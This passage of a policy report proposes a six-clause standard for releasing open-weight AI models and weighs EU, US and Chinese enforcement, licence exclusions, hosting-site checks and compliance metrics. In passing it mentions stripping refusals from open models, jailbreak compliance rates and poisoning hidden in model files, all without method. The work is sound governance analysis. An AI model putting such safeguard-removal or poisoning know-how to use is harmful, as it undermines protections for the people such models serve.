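2. Threshold. A developer notifies the AI Office or CAISI once it expects a model to use more than 10^25 FLOP, including post-training. Clauses 3 to 6 apply to that model, and to any other that reaches a published score in hacking or in chemical, biological or radiological work. Each new version counts as a new model.
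3. Test before release. At least 30 days before uploading the weights, the developer gives one of the two authorities access to the model and to a version modified as an attacker would modify it, at an agreed cost. If either version clearly exceeds every model that the public could download on 1 January of that year in one of those fields, the developer waits another 60 days. The wait ends early if someone else publishes an equally capable model.
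4. Safety report. On the day of release, the developer publishes the training compute, the number of active parameters and training tokens, the test scores of both versions and the cost of removing the safeguards. Working attack methods go only to the authorities and to those who can repair the software.
5. Provenance. The developer signs the files. Anyone who publishes an adapted version, or sells a product built on the model, names the original in a common format.
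6. Incident notice. A developer, hub or large host that learns of a serious incident involving the model tells either authority within 72 hours. That authority tells the other on the same day.

Most of the numbers have a precedent. The compute threshold comes from the EU, because the American states' figure of 10^26 would probably not cover even Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 30 days match the longest early-access period in Trump's June order, and the 72 hours come from New York's law. The 60-day wait has no precedent and would be the hardest number to agree on.

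Under the draft, GLM-5.3 would probably have fallen below the compute threshold but qualified through its hacking scores. If Z.ai had given the testers access when it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it could have uploaded the weights on 13 September at the earliest, instead of at the end of August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, so even 30 days is tight for testing. The extra wait would have lasted until 12 November unless an equally capable model had appeared first. With the full wait, defenders with access to Mythos Preview would have had about seven months to repair software before the release, instead of four to five. Z.ai voluntarily accepted a two-week delay, but it would lose far more customers by waiting three months.

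The next table matches the six clauses to existing law. In the US, contracts and voluntary guidelines could already implement all six, so the last column covers only duties that bind developers generally.

| Clause | EU legal basis | US legal basis | New law needed for a binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | AI Act, for models supplied commercially | NIST guidelines, voluntary | US |
| 2. Threshold | AI Act's compute threshold and notice; a delegated act could add capability tests | June 2026 order, voluntary and reportedly without American open models; state laws above 10^26 FLOP | US |
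| 3. Test before release | AI Act requires testing but no fixed access period or wait | Voluntary testing by CAISI; federal contracts | EU for the 30 and 60 days; US for the whole clause |
| 4. Safety report | AI Act and Code of Practice, for a report to the AI Office | California's law, for the largest developers; federal contracts | EU for full publication; US for a federal duty |
| 5. Provenance | A harmonised standard could cover developers | Federal contracts; ICTS rules for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries | Both |
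| 6. Incident notice | AI Act, for developers of models with systemic risk | California's law, and New York's from January 2027; federal contracts | EU for hubs and hosts; US for a federal duty |

The EU could now apply the first two clauses and much of the fourth and sixth. The US would need legislation from Congress to impose a general duty under any of them. In the talks, European negotiators would therefore be offering to adjust rules the EU already enforces, while American negotiators could promise only guidance and conditions on government purchases.

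Clause 3 would be the hardest to agree on, because Washington would have to give up its exemption for American open models and the Commission would have to reopen the AI Act. Negotiators could leave out the 60 days at first and make the 30 days voluntary, as the June order does. But they should insist on keeping the test of a modified version.

### Whether to bring China in

Macron's platform is for democracies, and there are practical reasons to start with a small group. Testers have to exchange details of working attacks, and American officials will not send those to Beijing. The EU and the US already disagree with each other, and adding a third party with a different view of what models may say about politics would slow the talks further. Neither the US nor the EU would accept a common list of forbidden answers.

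A group without China would be setting rules for models made mostly by developers outside the group. According to Bitter, the one question Évian left unanswered is whether a G7 framework that excludes China can have universal legitimacy. Beijing would also have no stake in defending a text it did not help write.

In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose that the US and China set up a technical working group on open-weight models. Their main argument is that talks on open weights require less trust than other arms-control-style talks, because researchers in either country can download a model and check it against a standard without inspectors or special equipment. They add that both governments want open models to flourish and that a disaster caused by an open model would turn the public in both countries against such models.

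China and the US have also begun similar work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully. A Chinese think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, much as CAISI does in the US.

Loke and Casper accept that each side has something to fear. Chinese officials value open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about losing control of the technology that others build on. Either side could use a safety standard against the other. Their argument about verification is strong for published weights but doesn't extend to the weeks before release, when only the developer has them. Clause 3 would therefore need either a Chinese tester whose results the other parties believed or a Chinese developer willing to give a foreign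 tester early access.

The US and Chinese governments are already talking about AI. After the leaders' summit in Beijing, American media reported that the agenda had included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Axios reported in September that Washington had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. None of the published outcomes concerns the release of model weights.

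It is probably best to negotiate some clauses between the EU and the US and others with China. The EU and the US can agree on the tests and keep the attack details to themselves, but publish the methods so that Z.ai or a Chinese institute can run the tests too. Incident notices are the natural subject to raise first with China, because a channel for them already exists on paper and both the US and China have banks to protect. The EU has its own reason to hurry, since it has no seat in the US-China dialogue. If those two countries agree on terms first, the EU may have to choose between accepting them and standing alone.

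### Countries outside the G7

Most governments have neither a leading developer nor a well-staffed testing institute. They mainly want cheap models that they can adapt to their own languages and that nobody can switch off. Scott and Pan observe that Beijing's offer to developing countries centres on open-source technology, in contrast to closed American systems. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian could strengthen that offer, because countries left off the American list would have even more reason to download Chinese models. Those countries would see a waiting period as a delay imposed by those who already have better models.

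The G7 has consulted these countries on some subjects but not much on this one. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers' meeting on 20 October only for the part on protecting minors, and the G7 and the OECD discussed AI security without them. The Hiroshima process reaches more countries. Its Friends Group had 66 members when it met in Tokyo in March, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August it had 70. Members support the process in spirit but take on no duty to test anything.

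The testing network already includes Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, so it is a better place to give outsiders a say. Negotiators could also add a clause that gives other countries something in return for the 60 days. The AI Office and CAISI would send test results and warnings to any government that asked, on the day they published them, and would help that country's hospitals and banks fix software that a new model could attack.

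## Checking whether developers abroad follow the standard

An agreement between the EU and the US would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. They would follow it only if ignoring it cost them business, or if they came to see testing before release as normal conduct. Political scientists and lawyers have a well-known theory for each route, but neither theory was developed for models that anyone can download for free.

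### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules that companies follow worldwide because they want access to its market. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* gives the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the prime example. Many multinationals applied it outside Europe too, and many governments copied it. Bradford sets five conditions for the effect to occur.

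For developers abroad to follow the standard, the market has to be too valuable for them to leave. Moonshot sells API access and seeks revenue from hosts, so it has income to lose. A laboratory that only uploads its model weights earns nothing from European users, so it loses little by ignoring their regulator.

The EU's AI Office can test published weights without anyone's permission, but it started enforcement with 36 people and can't easily collect a fine in China.

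The rules have to be strict, because a company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell everywhere else. The EU's rules are strict enough for now, but a joint EU-US text softened to win US support might not be.

The rules also have to apply to something that can't leave the regulator's jurisdiction. Bradford contrasts consumers, who mostly stay where they live, with capital, which can leave. European users of open models stay in Europe, but they can download a model from a server on another continent, so the developer never has to enter the European market.

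Lastly, the company must find it impractical to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Open weights meet this condition better than almost any other product. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the EU has tested the same file that Brazilians and Kenyans will download. Releasing a safer version for Europe would be pointless because Europeans could download the version released elsewhere.

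The effect should therefore be strongest on developers that also sell something in Europe, and the early evidence roughly fits. In March 2026 only four providers had published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Five days after enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now also lists summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. ByteDance has a large European business to protect in TikTok. The AI Office's late-August requests for missing summaries probably helped, though none of these companies has said so.

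A summary takes little effort to write, so writing one is weak evidence that a company would delay a release. Before enforcement began, Mok expected the Brussels effect to be weaker for AI because the US and China compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own models.

### The norm life cycle

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, two American political scientists, described in 1998 how a norm spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm passes a tipping point and others adopt it quickly, largely to protect their reputation. Finally, it becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone argues about it.

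Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reached its tipping point before a third of states had adopted it. They thought reaching it also depended on "critical" states, without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. Their example was the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported by May 1997. More than 120 states signed the treaty that December.

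Advocates are still campaigning for open models to be tested before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a typical proposal, would require the most intensive testing, with a third-party audit, for open releases that surpass the best closed models, and standard tests for those that match them. Developers would also have to retest after any material change in training, tools or form of release. The strictest requirements would not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well behind the best closed models but ahead of every other model people can download.

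A third of the 11 developers in the November ranking would be four, and Moonshot would clearly be critical. But unlike a country that refuses to sign the landmine treaty, which keeps its own mines, a developer that refuses to wait supplies its model to everyone. So while four or five companies might be enough to make safety reports normal, a waiting period works only if nearly every developer with a comparable model observes it.

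Reputation may matter somewhat in China too. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI. It plans a second listing in Shanghai. Its investors have a reason to ask about safety that a private company's owners may not have.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

A developer can try to use a licence to separate the European market from others, although it can't split a file into a European and a foreign version. Meta did this with its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Its acceptable use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from individuals "domiciled in" the EU and companies with their "principal place of business" there.

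According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a Berlin start-up may not build on these models, but a Californian competitor may, even with engineers in a Berlin office. The competitor may also sell the result to Germans. The rule therefore put European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the models out of Europe. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta's stated reason in 2024 was "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

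On 9 July 2026, Meta dropped the EU ban on multimodal access from its API terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to companies' terms. The change applies to Meta's own service, but the FAQ still lists the restriction for the downloadable models from Llama 3.2 to Llama 4.

In October Meta returned to open release with a newer multimodal model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" but no European exclusion. A European company should still check the actual licence. The November ranking does not include this model, so the American position may be better than that ranking suggests.

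Tencent's exclusion was broader. The licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It also forbids anyone to use or display the model's output in those places, so a designer in Tokyo could make a poster with the model but could not display it in Paris. Courts in Hong Kong hear disputes over the licence.

Tencent changed course with its language model Hy3, which it released in July under the Apache 2.0 licence for developers worldwide (Tencent, 2026). On the company's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked it for listening to feedback and removing the block. Returning to Europe probably required little compliance work. Hy3 has 21 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and open-source models below that threshold are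 exempt from most of the paperwork. The licences of older models still contain the exclusion.

An exclusion clause shifts the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a European product, and it deters companies that take legal advice. It does not stop criminals, because a copied file runs the same way inside the EU as outside it.

A standard should state that developers must test their models even if they exclude a region. The EU might struggle to enforce that against a developer that stays out of its market, but an American rule could still apply to Meta. Officials could also count the exclusion clauses in the licences of leading models each year. If the number rose after the standard took effect, developers would be avoiding it.

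### Hosts, clouds, coding tools and buyers

Most users get an open model through a company that the EU or the US can regulate. When Meta launched Muse Spark Open, seven companies offered it through an API and four offered the weights for download. These companies included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Such companies could check models on the authorities' behalf. The costs below are rough estimates.

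| Intermediary | What it could check | Cost | How users could go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | That a model above the threshold has a notification and a safety report | Minutes per model | Download it from another site |
| Cloud provider | The same documents, plus an outside test of each model it sells | Days of testing, or little if a public institute has done it | Rent bare chips and load a private copy |
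| Coding tool | The name and version of the model inside | Almost nothing, since the company already knows | Connect a different model to the tool |
| Large buyer | Its suppliers' lists of models and test results | A contract clause and some staff time | Staff use an unapproved model, or a supplier leaves one off the list |

Hosting sites already have some of the tools needed to enforce a standard. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* describes a barrier on Hugging Face with a message that Meta had disallowed access to Llama 3.2's multimodal models in the EU. The site could use a similar barrier to block access to a model whose developer had not filed a safety report. But Tencent put Hy3 on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, on the first day, so a user blocked on one site could have gone to the other.

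Fedasiuk (2026) proposes going further in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*. The Commerce Department would use its ICTS powers to make hosting sites document where models come from and scan files for known signs of poisoning, which means faults deliberately hidden in a model. Congress would extend software liability to model distribution, so a site that skipped basic checks could be held legally responsible.

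His evidence is mostly about tampering. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though a suspicious file is not necessarily harmful. That July another firm, Pillar Security, reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, and Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. A scan for tampering would not flag GLM-5.3, because its hacking skill is a normal part of the model. Liability for tampered files would therefore protect honest users but do little about misuse.

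Fedasiuk suggests minimum scores on safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks, for models that cloud providers host. In one of those tests, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests and comparable American models with 8%, so a minimum score would probably have kept R1 off American clouds. But users can remove the refusals that such a score measures, so a cloud provider would learn more from testing the modified model.

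The main objection to liability is the burden on small developers. If the threat of lawsuits led Hugging Face to spend one hour reviewing each of its 200,000 or more text-generation models, the work would take about 110 people a full year. The site would be more likely to charge for uploads, demand proof of identity or delete whatever it could not review than to hire them, and this would hurt hobbyists and students first. Fedasiuk himself warns that each extra check could push developers towards less regulated sites, including Chinese ones that screen nothing.

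Kaffee and Longpre (2025) find in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that hobbyists and small groups who repackage large models matter more than policymakers assume. These developers often "quantise" a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on cheaper machines. One popular repackaged version can affect adoption as much as a major new model. Kaffee works on EU policy for Hugging Face, which has an interest in the question, but the finding is based on download records.

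Narrow liability would avoid most of the damage. A site or cloud provider would be liable only if it offered a model above the threshold without the required documents, or kept offering a file after an authority warned it of a specific fault. That would mean checking perhaps a few dozen new models a year, plus their most popular derivatives.

### Measuring uptake

Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Officials can still count what developers publish. The table covers five open releases from the second half of 2026. Its last column gives the AI Accountability Lab's grades for the training-data summary, first for transparency and then for usefulness.

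| Release | Safety results published | Outside testing before release | Test with safeguards removed | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Hacking scores | None known | None known | None listed |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking scores | Yes, by chosen partners | None known | None listed |
| Hy3 (China) | None in the announcement | None known | None known | C+ / C |
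| Muse Spark Open (US) | Model card, with a full report to follow | None known | None known | C / D+, for Muse Spark |
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Benchmark results, with a further review on request | Yes | Yes | B+ / A+ |

Four of the five developers published some safety results, two arranged outside testing and one tested a version without safeguards. Five models are too few for a reliable percentage, but the same columns would work for every leading release. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework. It promised the full evaluation report "soon", so it would have missed the draft standard's deadline, which is the day of release.

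The Swiss universities' project has the most thorough process. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a manual review that could block the release. The team also gave outside testers copies of the model with its refusals removed, which shows that the clause on testing modified models is workable. But Apertus is a public project with no customers to lose to a faster rival, so it offers little evidence about whether Moonshot would accept the clause.

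No known count exists for signed provenance. An official could produce one in a day by checking the download pages of the leading models.

The training-data summaries allow a rough comparison by region. The tracker lists at least one summary from two of the seven Chinese developers in the November ranking, two of the three American ones, and Mistral, the only European one. Only Nvidia's summary clearly covers the model in the ranking. Western companies have gaps too. The lab could not find summaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss or IBM's recent Granite models.

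Europe also does poorly on other scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covered 13 companies. Seven of them, including six American companies, submitted their own reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic did not.

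Government tests are a useful check on what companies publish. CAISI released five reports on Chinese open models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security. China also has a tester, CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated nine of them a medium risk. Most of CAICT's reported results don't name the model, so a buyer can't tell which one did badly. A modest first request in any talks with Beijing would be for CAICT to name the models.

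### How failure would show

If developers complied only on paper, they would publish more reports without giving more information, and the training-data summaries already look like this. Between August and the latest count, the number of summaries the AI Accountability Lab had found rose from 39 to 80, but the number missing rose from 20 to 46, so the share published fell from 66% to 63%. The lab kept adding models to its search, which may explain the drop.

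The quality was also poor. In August the average grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template asks which websites a company has crawled, but the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that named them. Several companies had put the document where few people would look. Safety reports could be uninformative too, for example if they give a score for a "modified" model without saying how much effort went into modifying it. CAISI and the AI Office could guard against this by repeating a few published tests each quarter and publishing their own scores beside the developers'.

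Relabelled derivatives, such as Cursor's Composer 2, are harder to count because the people responsible don't announce them. Testers could take the 100 most popular derivatives each year and compare their weights with those of known models, since light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A growing share with no declared origin would mean the provenance clause was failing. Broken signatures would be a poor measure because legitimate quantising breaks them too. Disclosure is also declining more generally. Kaffee and Longpre report that most downloaded models disclosed something meaningful about their training data in 2022, but fewer than 40% did by 2025.

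Standards would have split if the same model passed in Shanghai and failed in Brussels, or if countries began to accept only one side's certificate. China has the institutions to set its own standard. Mok notes that Beijing wants the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments have the main say, to lead on AI standards. Beijing could also promote its tests through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi wants to use for cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Two sets of tests would be tolerable if each side published its methods, because developers could run both. Secret tests would be damaging, and the White House's testing framework is already secret.

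If open releases largely stopped, developers would keep their best models closed, and the gap between the best open and closed models would widen well beyond half a year. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. In a July speech, Xi called for openness as well as security and control, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. The Straits Times reports that the talks about curbing overseas access also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

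Meta's decisions will also be worth watching. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the company planned to publish version 1.2 of Muse Spark but had not decided about the stronger version 1.3. If American and European releases continued while Chinese ones stopped, Beijing's policy would be the more likely cause. If all three slowed soon after the standard took effect, the 60-day wait would be the first thing to suspect and should be shortened.
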